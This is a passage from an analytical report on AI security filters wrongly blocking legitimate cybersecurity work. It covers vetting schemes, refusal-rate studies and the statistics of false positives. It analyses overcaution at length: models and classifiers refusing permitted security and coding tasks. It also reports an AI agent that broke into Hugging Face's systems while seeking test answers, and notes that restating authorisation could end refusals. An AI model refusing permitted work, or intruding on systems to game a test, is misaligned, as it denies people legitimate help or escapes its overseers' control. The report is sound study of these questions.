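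The "hours instead of days" figure also doesn't measure how much the refusals slowed the work. Hugging Face was comparing AI analysis with the usual way of doing the work, not GLM-5.2 with a Fable 5 that didn't refuse. Robinson objects that there is no evidence that existing forensic methods would have failed, and notes that a company built on language models has a reason to promote them for every task. He is right that the figure doesn't show those methods would have failed, since the company itself estimated that the work would have taken days without AI. Several extra days would still matter if an intruder held working credentials.

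Hugging Face may also have been lucky that its intruder was an agent looking for answers to a test. Forlini's report on the timeline quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Criminals trying to encrypt a company's files would not be so careful, and a delay of a few hours could then affect how many machines the company saves. The critics' claim about incidents is therefore plausible. In their best-known case, filters interfered with a legitimate response, but the case does not show that the delay caused measurable harm.

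### Whether Hugging Face should have needed a hosted model

Robinson also questions the decision to use hosted models at all. He thinks it unwise to send data about a live incident to another company without a strong contract and a clear view of the legal risks, and equally unwise to depend on a tool that the other company can switch off. He adds that the outside company might have turned out to be responsible for the attack. That point is somewhat weaker because the models named in the timeline belong to Anthropic, not OpenAI.

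If incident data should stay in-house, the filters kept Hugging Face from doing something it shouldn't have been doing. This objection is strong for live credentials and customer records but weaker for attack commands and exploit code, which are what Hugging Face says the safeguards blocked. A team could send those after removing the secrets. Many teams also have little choice but to use outside models. Cisco Talos says most can't realistically run the strongest class of models themselves and have in effect outsourced the "brain" of their security operations to a few providers. Robinson objects more to what Hugging Face did than to its advice to keep a local model, which he considers sensible.

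Other firms would find that advice harder to follow. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the staff and hardware to change models within days of discovering an attack. Cisco Talos concedes that most organisations could not have done the same. The case is therefore limited as evidence about a typical firm. Most firms would suffer more from a refusal, because they have nothing to switch to, but the critics' remedy would also cost them more.

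Cisco Talos describes several ways to prepare, each with drawbacks. Running a model on private hardware gives a firm full control, but the processors can take months to obtain and specialists are scarce. Renting dedicated machines from a company that adds no filters of its own avoids the hardware problem, but these machines are often in short supply, and shared ones may bring the filters back. A firm can also keep using a hosted model for most work and install a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model the firm controls. It must then maintain two systems, and the two models may interpret the same request differently. The most speculative proposal is for companies in one industry to pay for a shared model, but they might all need it at once if an attack hit the whole sector.

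Verified access might have saved Hugging Face from having to look for another model, but only if the company had that access before the attack and it covered this kind of analysis. Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

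## The case for vetting users instead of judging each request

A filter that checks only a request's text cannot distinguish a contracted penetration tester from an intruder who sends the same request. Users can say they have permission, but so can attackers, and the claim sometimes makes a refusal more likely. Supporters of vetting therefore want providers to check who users are and what they do, and to loosen the filters for those who pass.

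Vetting has to separate legitimate users from attackers whose requests are worded the same way. Suppose, for example, that a provider receives 10,000 such requests for help with moving between machines, 9,900 from authorised testers and 100 from attackers. It can block them all and stop 9,900 legitimate requests, or allow them all and help with 100 attacks. Now suppose the provider verifies accounts, and 60 percent of the legitimate requests come from verified accounts, as do 5 percent of the malicious ones, sent by attackers who stole an account or lied to get verified. Allowing only requests from verified accounts would let through 5,940 legitimate requests and 5 malicious ones, but would still block 3,960 legitimate requests.

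Vetting works well in this example because it admits testers at twelve times the rate it admits attackers. It would help much less if few testers applied, or if the filters kept blocking those who had passed. If verified testers still had 20 percent of their requests blocked, only 4,752 requests would get through.

Verification may also deter attackers. Someone willing to lie to a chatbot may not want to give a company a passport and a live selfie, and the provider knows whom to report if a verified user breaks into a computer system.

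### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme under the name Daybreak. It split the scheme into two tiers in August, as announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for common defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and vulnerability research, and gives access to models that OpenAI trains specially for security. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the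 company at first offered it to only a small number of approved customers, because it feared that attackers could use the model to do much more damage.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan and to protect their account with a physical security key, a small device they need to sign in. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a company called Persona carries out the identity check, which includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

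OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. An organisation fills in a form about its security work, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible for Blue, Red or both.

The benefit depends on the model. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol, but its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without Red. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals only by using a less capable model.

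Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for organisations, bans credential theft, denial-of-service attacks and other abuse, and forbids customers from sharing or selling their access. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the contract and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must pay, and the usual cap on its liability does not apply.

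In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reported thousands of enrolled defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI's instructions for applicants give no target time for a decision.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. All three include the Mythos models, which have looser filters than Fable. In July, Moussouris expected most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. That is now less certain because even an individual bug bounty hunter on a paid plan can apply.

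| Tier | Open to | Main uses | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage | No stated target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | No stated target |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Two days |
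| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating known attackers | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | No set target |

Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work. Individuals also show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A penetration testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme, for example with an outside audit, and confirm that someone with authority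 over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference. Anthropic's page on the program does not say how many people or organisations have joined.

The company applies the same idea to biology through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work does not carry over, so the ordinary biology filter still applies when a verified malware analyst asks about a biological virus.

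### What approval changes

Approved users still get blocked. Anthropic tells them to expect some refusals and classifier blocks while it refines its safeguards, even for work their tier allows. OpenAI says that Daybreak leaves some safeguards in place, and that a request may fail because a system classifies it as too ambiguous to complete safely.

OpenAI has published some figures on how much difference approval makes. It tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent for a user with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent.

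Blue removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. Verifying the user and switching off the filters therefore achieved almost nothing for this kind of work, and OpenAI had to train another model. The earlier Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 percent of the same requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that researchers using it ran into persistent refusals.

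Blue may still be useful despite these figures. OpenAI does not intend it for exploit chains, and the test leaves out log analysis and incident response, where the separate filters may do more of the blocking. The test also cannot measure how many of the completed requests would be legitimate in practice. For example, one sample prompt asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, which could serve either a tester or a thief.

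Some approved users are still blocked because nobody has turned on their access. At OpenAI, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and users of the Codex app then have to switch it on themselves, since it is off by default. At Anthropic, administrators of business accounts usually have to assign the access to the right people or workspaces. A responder who discovers during an attack that these steps were missed faces the same restrictions as an unverified user.

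Responders who have not applied are in a worse position. Anthropic aims to process Defense Access applications in two days, which is quick for an identity check and down from the seven business days it quoted in early October. But two days is nearly half as long as the intruder spent inside Hugging Face, and a company that uses Mythos through an outside cloud provider waits about five business days more. Defense Access explicitly covers incident response, so it should help a company that already has it, but getting it takes too long in an emergency.

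### Who is left out

In July, SANS wrote that defenders outside a trusted-access programme were "almost everyone". Both companies have since widened their programmes, but several groups still have trouble getting in, and some people will not want to apply.

An engineer who blogs as techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were building. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objects to waiting several business days, handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention to apply for verification that may be refused. The complaint about data is partly wrong, because Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it. The other objections are reasonable. Anthropic says nobody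 needs verification for everyday secure development, which is roughly what the engineer was doing.

Vetting doesn't help people who never apply, even if the provider would approve all of them. A full-time malware analyst has good reason to spend an afternoon on an application, but a programmer who runs into the filter twice a year may not bother, and probably won't think of the work as security work. Moussouris's point that ordinary debugging is part of defence applies here too, so verification can help security professionals a great deal without helping most of the people who fix vulnerabilities.

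Freelancers can be approved only for the lower tier. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, and Anthropic's approval of an individual covers that person's own research but not client work. A freelancer could register a company, but Anthropic requires a small firm without one of the recognised credentials to be at least a year old and have two testers with offensive security certificates. A one-person consultancy can't meet the second requirement, so it needs the accreditation or the CVE credit.

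Established firms face an additional step if they do security work for customers, which is a penetration testing firm's whole business. Anthropic requires separate approval before a company can use its access for this work, and aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI lists penetration testing among the uses of Red, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary approval, and it refers customers with outward-facing work to a partner programme.

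Adult students can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic as individuals, though OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and Anthropic excludes users on its free plan. A university can also apply to Anthropic as an organisation. Providing evidence is harder, because someone learning penetration testing has no client references or published findings yet, and would have to practise on something else until they did.

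Nationality or location can also decide whether an applicant is approved. OpenAI says that Daybreak "isn't available in every region" and that it cannot approve an account where the scheme is unavailable. In October, Anthropic listed among its criteria the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. These criteria are sensible if a government can order a local company to lend it the model, but they also mean that a hospital's security team may fail because of where the hospital is, even if there is nothing against the people on the team. The same applicant could also pass one company's check and fail the other's, because Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among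 its approved users.

Users can also lose access after being approved. In the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reports getting access in April, before OpenAI began requiring stronger account security. The user's work address wasn't eligible for the new settings, so OpenAI's support staff suggested opening an account with a personal one. The user passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI then said that it couldn't verify the user or that the account was ineligible. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical problem in its verification process caused it to remove access from a number of individual Blue accounts. Their owners had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a denial or explain the checks behind it.

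### Misuse of verified accounts

An attacker gains more by stealing a verified account than an ordinary one. In OpenAI's test, an attacker who took over a Red account could have got answers to 95 percent of the advanced requests, compared with 1.5 percent from an ordinary account. Both companies have tightened their rules to reduce this risk. OpenAI's physical keys make it much harder to get into an individual's account with a stolen password. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in even for Defense Access, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, which anyone who obtains them can use.

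These measures do little to stop a legitimate user who turns to crime, or an employee who uses the access to do a favour for a friend. Anthropic asks organisations applying for Red Team Access to confirm that they run background checks, and it caps the number of users. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that it inspects the contract for each job. They verify that someone is a real tester and then largely take that person's word about the target. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, includes the caveat that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

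For that reason, neither company has stopped judging requests. Anthropic keeps data from most verified users to look for misuse, and by default it requires that its staff be able to review automated flags. It has largely kept the program off Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak users. In practice, vetting lets a provider loosen its filter rather than replace it, and rely more on what it can find out afterwards.

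SANS raises a different objection, that vetting users does not control the model. An identity check would not have stopped the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because no outside user was involved. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment as well as misuse. It urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they run, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

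Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, doubts that restricting models to selected users can work at all. He argues that any lead the American companies have is now only a few months, and that an attacker can download Kimi K3, which rivals the American models in performance. This is a serious objection to treating vetting as a permanent barrier, but OpenAI defends Daybreak as a head start, a way to get strong models to defenders before attackers use comparable ones at scale. A few months could be valuable if defenders use them to find and patch flaws. That is a reason to admit defenders quickly, since a queue for Red Team Access that runs past two weeks uses up part of the lead.

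### What would show that vetting works

The most direct evidence would be block rates for the same users before and after approval. However, users may attempt harder work once they expect the model to help, so their block rate could stay the same even if approval helped them a great deal. A provider could avoid this problem by taking legitimate requests it blocked before approval and rerunning them under the new settings. The closest evidence is OpenAI's completion rates, which compare tiers on a fixed set of requests. OpenAI wrote those requests to cover advanced techniques, so the rates are weak evidence about most defenders' daily work.

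Rejection rates would need some detail to show how much legitimate work the schemes exclude. A provider that turned away 40 percent of applicants might be catching impostors or rejecting honest freelancers. Figures by country, size of organisation and reason for refusal would help, as would the share of rejected applicants who later succeed with better documents, since most of those were presumably legitimate the first time. Providers would also need to estimate how many blocked users never apply. OpenAI's figure of 2,000 organisations and workspaces comes without a total to compare it with.

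The third figure is misuse by approved accounts. Ideally, providers would count stolen accounts separately from users who abused their own, and would also report the rate for unverified users. The pages where OpenAI and Anthropic explain their schemes to applicants include neither rejection rates nor counts of misuse. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because verified users have permission to do things that look like attacks. A provider that finds no misuse among them may have admitted only honest people, or may be unable to tell which of the users' targets agreed to the test.

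## How often legitimate security work is blocked

Vetting is worth more effort when the ordinary filters block more legitimate work. Published rates of blocked legitimate work range from zero to nearly 100 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Some count a model's own refusals and others count classifier blocks, either per question or per session. Definitions of legitimate work also differ.

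### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which teams of students defend live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one request, written by a defender while under attack, and one reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, treat every request as legitimate because the competition authorised the work. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm unable to".

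By this count the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for system hardening (closing off weak points in a computer's configuration), 34.3 percent for malware analysis, 22.7 percent for vulnerability assessment and 18.9 percent for incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis.

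The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing at least one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. Claiming permission also seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a contest, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers use them in jailbreaks.

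Neither comparison isolates the effect of the wording. The paper calls the requests with and without attack words semantically equivalent, but the researchers did not match them, and a student who writes "exploit" may want something closer to an attack. The paper's own analysis supports this possibility. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of a request ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83 percent of the time. A model that used only the attack words and the claims of permission did so 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

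When the researchers had a language model delete the claim of permission from requests that included one, the refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. However, they appear to have rewritten only the requests that a model had already refused. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change, and the study did not control for this.

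*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design to study refusals in biology. It contains 47 sets of three requests that share the same framing and differ only in how risky the biology is, so a difference in refusals within a set reflects the risk and not the phrasing. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of identical prompts. An average like Scale AI's 12.2 percent might therefore have been very different if the same students had used three other models.

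Some of the highest rates in the competition study are also based on very few requests. The highest, 50.0 percent, was for requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission. The other published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

Some of the refusals may also have been justified. One student, who wanted to train competitors, asked Llama for a "sprayer" that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. Llama refused. The student had a good reason, but the tool would work just as well for an attacker, and a provider could defend the refusal under its own policy.

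The program that detected refusals also made errors. It would count some vague answers as refusals, as well as helpful answers that warned a tool "could be used for" harm. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand to check it. The program's labels matched theirs 80 percent of the time, but it flagged 50 percent of the replies as refusals, compared with the researchers' 35 percent. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

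That conclusion may be too modest. A random sample would have contained about 12 percent flagged replies, not 50 percent, so the sample must have over-represented them. If the researchers drew 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies, their figures imply that 35 of the flagged replies were not refusals and 5 of the unflagged replies were. Because unflagged replies were far more common in the full set of 2,390 conversations, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the corrected refusal rate would still be about 12 percent.

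The study's age is a bigger problem. Its models date from 2024, and their refusals came from training. Today's hosted models also have separate classifiers in front of them, which the competition could not test.

### Tests of current filters

CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark from Meta, measured a "false refusal rate" for security requests, but it used synthetic exercises and tested models that are long out of date. A benchmark from November covers much newer models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

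*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) collected 430 pieces of software with known vulnerabilities and gave a model working as an agent three separate tasks for each. The first was to find a vulnerability in the source code and explain it. The second was to build a proof of concept, which shows that a vulnerability is real, for example with a file that crashes the program. The third was to build an exploit that does something an attacker would want, such as running commands on the machine.

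Proofs of concept are hard to classify because some merely crash a program and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would need less work to become an attack. The researchers' main analysis counts all 430 code analysis jobs and the 157 proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, and the other 703 jobs as risky. Any two experts agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a proof of concept should be rated 1 or 2 rather than 3 or 4.

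Five of the seven hosted models refused every risky job, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. Filters caused nearly all of the refusals. Of the 5,614 refusals by hosted models, 5,586 came from the provider's filter or from a switch to a weaker model. The trained refusals that Scale AI measured hardly matter now for this kind of work. The benchmark counts a switch as a refusal, although the user would sometimes have received an answer from the weaker model.

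The refusal rates of 28 to 62 percent on safe jobs reflect both deliberate policy and error. All five models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 safe ones. The benchmark would count a filter designed to block all proofs of concept and allow all code analysis as refusing 27 percent of safe jobs. GPT-6 Astra's 28 percent rate therefore comes almost entirely from refusing proofs of concept.

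The refusal rate for code analysis alone is more informative, and it follows from the published figures:

| Model | Code analysis jobs refused, of 430 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 1 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 104 | 24 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 209 | 49 percent |

Anthropic has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities since Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5's filter blocked about half of this work. If the same rule applies to that model, those blocks were false positives by Anthropic's standard as well as the user's.

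Astra's result suggests that a filter can allow code analysis and still stop exploits. But the benchmark makes the distinction easy, because each job's instructions plainly request an explanation, a demonstration or an attack. Astra's filter stopped 863 of the 865 refused jobs immediately, so it probably relied on those instructions. In real investigations, people seldom state which of the three they want, and they can move from one to another within a few questions.

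The filters also did a poor job of separating safer proofs of concept from riskier ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0 percent of the safer ones but only 75.8 percent of the riskier ones. Opus 4.8 is also Fable's fallback, so a Fable user who is blocked when asking for a file that reproduces a crash could easily be blocked again.

Saebo and colleagues also tested claims of permission, in a fairer comparison than the student competition's. On a subset of 50 pieces of software, they gave models the same jobs with and without a short explanation, such as that the user was testing a client's systems with written authorisation. Opus 5.5 did 39 of 73 safe jobs without an explanation and between 27 and 37 with one, doing worst when the user mentioned a university assignment. Three other models hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to do risky jobs. Each model did each job once, so the smaller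 differences may be chance.

Older and cheaper models could react differently. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts to break into a test system, framed as authorised penetration testing. Whenever a model refused, restating the authorisation once was enough to end the refusal. An honest explanation can therefore help, hurt or do nothing, depending on the model and its filter, and users cannot know which in advance.

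Every job in the benchmark involves software with a known vulnerability, and none involves reading alerts, configuring a firewall or installing patches. At the other extreme, *SkillShield* (2026), a paper on security instructions for coding agents, includes a test of six models on 731 ordinary software tasks. With any of five existing defences in place, the models refused none of the tasks on safety grounds. That test used single requests and did not follow the work through to the end, so it would miss a block that came an hour into a session. Most system administration probably falls between these two tests.

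### What the providers' figures measure

Providers can see all the traffic but publish few absolute false-positive rates. The most useful early ones come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters built mainly to stop help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters wrongly blocked 1.50 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test, or about 17 times the rate. Larger classifiers blocked fewer harmless questions while stopping as many attacks, so the researchers thought better classifiers could reduce the problem.

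When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, not an estimate of that share. It is also a rate per session, which can differ greatly from a rate per request.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of legitimate requests, or one in 2,000. If *f* is this rate and *n* is the number of requests in a session, the chance of at least one false flag in the session is

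1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance of at least one false positive in a session of 100 requests is 1 − 0.9995<sup>100</sup>, or about 4.9 percent. For an agent that makes 1,000 requests while it works through a large codebase, it is about 39 percent. A filter that almost never errs on a single request can therefore interrupt long jobs often, and people who use agents will think less of it than people who chat.

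The same formula shows that a false alarm rate per session means little without the number of requests per session. If false alarms occurred in 5 percent of sessions, the rate per request would be about 0.05 percent with 100 requests in every session and about 0.5 percent with ten.

The formula assumes that each request has the same independent chance of a false flag. This is not quite true, because a log or file that triggers the filter once may trigger it again with every later message. False flags then cluster in a few sessions and ruin them. For a given rate per request, fewer people are affected than the formula predicts, but each is affected much more.

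Anthropic's figure is an average over all users, so it is also a poor measure of how often the filter interrupts security staff. If security work made up 3 percent of sessions, the filter could interrupt every security session and the statement would still be true, as long as it interrupted fewer than about 2 percent of the rest.

Anthropic's later figures are mostly relative, so they don't show how often false positives still occur. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Anthropic promised 60 percent fewer cybersecurity false positives with Fable 5.1, and about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session for Claude Code users. Anthropic said the model's filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Even if the 60 percent reduction and the later 55 percent cut for Fable 5.2 measured the same thing and could be compounded, the result would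 be 18 percent of an unknown starting rate. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that "many queries" on cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models.

OpenAI is vaguer, saying in its developer guide that it expects the checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic". This has the same weakness as an average over all sessions. Before Astra's release, OpenAI predicted "more friction than we ultimately intend". It also said that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, but that claim concerns only the model's own behaviour, and the November benchmark suggests that filters now cause nearly all the problems in security work.

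The "very low rates of over-refusal" mentioned in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 refer to how the model itself handles topics such as user wellbeing and political bias, not to the cybersecurity filter. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on security-related coding, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Anthropic has published one figure showing how its filters affect work outside security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their filters, so the filters must cause any gap between their scores on the same test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 agent tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which "less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

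The gap amounts to about three tasks out of 66. The filters may have fired on more tasks, since the fallback model can complete some itself. But each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true effect could be much smaller. By November the filters seem to have improved. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the tests differ, but the smaller one suggests that false alarms on scientific computing have become rare. This is little evidence about security work, for which Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores.

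### Outside tests of Fable 5

Other organisations tested Fable 5 in June with its filters on, mainly to find out how capable it was. The filters interfered with the tests, and the resulting failures give a rough measure of how often legitimate work is blocked. DeepLearning.AI collected three of these tests in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A fourth, the anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, was designed to measure false positives directly.

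| Tester | Material | Blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8 percent of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35 percent of tasks |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100 percent |
| Anonymous | 120 academic multiple-choice questions | 36 percent (43 questions) |

The first two rates are well above 5 percent, but they don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations do. Most of the blocks at Artificial Analysis were on science questions. Vals AI also ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had stopped, and 55.56 percent when those questions counted as failures, so the filters must have stopped at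 least 37.6 percent of the questions.

The Vals AI figure for cybersecurity is the most striking, and it fits the suspicion that the launch average hid a very high rate among specialists. But cybersecurity benchmark questions often require exactly what Anthropic wanted to block, such as a working exploit. Without a breakdown by type of question, we can't tell how many of the blocks were mistakes by anyone's standard.

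The anonymous test is small, but its questions are specified more precisely. It put 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. Opus answered all 120. Fable's filters blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology (including one about natural selection in giraffes), 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

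This is weak evidence about today's filters. One unknown person ran the test once, with few questions per subject, and the pattern matches the original biology filter, which Anthropic replaced in August. The result is even less informative for security, because zero blocks in 15 questions is compatible with a true block rate as high as 18 percent. The questions were also multiple-choice and textbook-style, unlike the requests that come up in security work. Still, together with the Vals AI result, the test suggests that the filter blocked practical requests and let theory pass, so it would have blocked working analysts often while rarely affecting students.

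### What complaints add

Users' complaints describe routine work that benchmarks leave out. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises an article in The Register about Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released with a new classifier. Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports on GitHub in April 2026 about prompts wrongly flagged as policy violations, and the number had risen sharply since October 2025. The filter flagged ordinary software conversations, teaching material for a security lab and prompts in Russian. It also did not recognise some users' approved exemptions for security work when they used the API.

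Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, was blocked from using a tool that did no security work. He had set up Claude to read about a dozen technology news sites each day and list the important articles. The tool ran without problems for a couple of months, and then Sonnet 5 refused to run it. Another Claude session attributed the refusal to the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in a description Claude had written of one of the sites. A model's explanation of a filter is not strong evidence, but the tool worked again in a new session after Loukides changed the wording.

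The original session never recovered. It returned the same error whatever Loukides typed, and it would not even save the corrected file. This is an example of the bunching of false flags described above. His session might add dozens of false flags to a count of flagged requests, but it would add only one to a count of flagged sessions.

Andrew Ng and techtipsy both described blocked code reviews. Their reports are consistent with the November benchmark, in which two of the three models above refused a substantial share of requests for plain code analysis.

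Complaints like these show that an error happens, and sometimes how. A block rate would not have revealed that an approved exemption failed in the API, or that one careless phrase can disable a session. Complaints can also give early warning of a new problem. If they jump in the week that a provider changes its classifier, the change is the likely cause.

The GitHub reports don't show how often legitimate work is blocked, because nobody knows how many legitimate requests went through. Thirty reports in a month could come from a filter that errs once in a thousand requests or once in a million. The rise in reports since October 2025 may reflect stricter filters, but Claude Code may also have gained users, and people are more likely to file a report when they see others complaining. The reports may also undercount blocks, because most people who hit one probably rephrase the request, accept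 the weaker model's answer or open another tool instead of complaining. Everyone who complains considers their own work legitimate, but the provider often cannot confirm that it is.

### The figure that is missing

None of these numbers measures the block rate on a representative sample of real security and administration work. The competition requests are real, but students wrote them for models no longer in use. The November benchmark tests recent filters, but only on a narrow, hand-picked set of jobs. The providers' averages cover real work under real filters, but they combine security staff with all other users.

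How often a filter blocks a user's requests depends heavily on the mix of work they do. Suppose a filter blocks 1 percent of routine administration, such as reading logs and configuring firewalls, and 49 percent of code analysis, as Opus 5.5's did in the benchmark. It would block about 6 percent of all requests from an administrator who does code analysis in a tenth of them, and about 44 percent from a code auditor who does it in nine tenths. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers consider how often legitimate users make each kind of request when deciding what to refuse. Benchmark designers could use the same information to weight their results, but they would need to get it from logs of defenders' actual work.

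To measure this usefully, researchers would run such logs from a range of organisations through the deployed filters, with the earlier messages and files included. People who know the jobs would then label each block twice, once by the provider's written policy and once by whether the user had permission to do the work. The first count would show how often the filter blocks requests that the policy allows. The second would show how much legitimate work the policy itself rules out, which a better classifier could not fix.

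## What account bans and appeals reveal

Anthropic says little about how many legitimate requests it blocks, but it does publish the number of accounts it bans. It first did so in February 2025, along with the number of appeals and overturned bans. The latest figures, published in July 2026, are far higher.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
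|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
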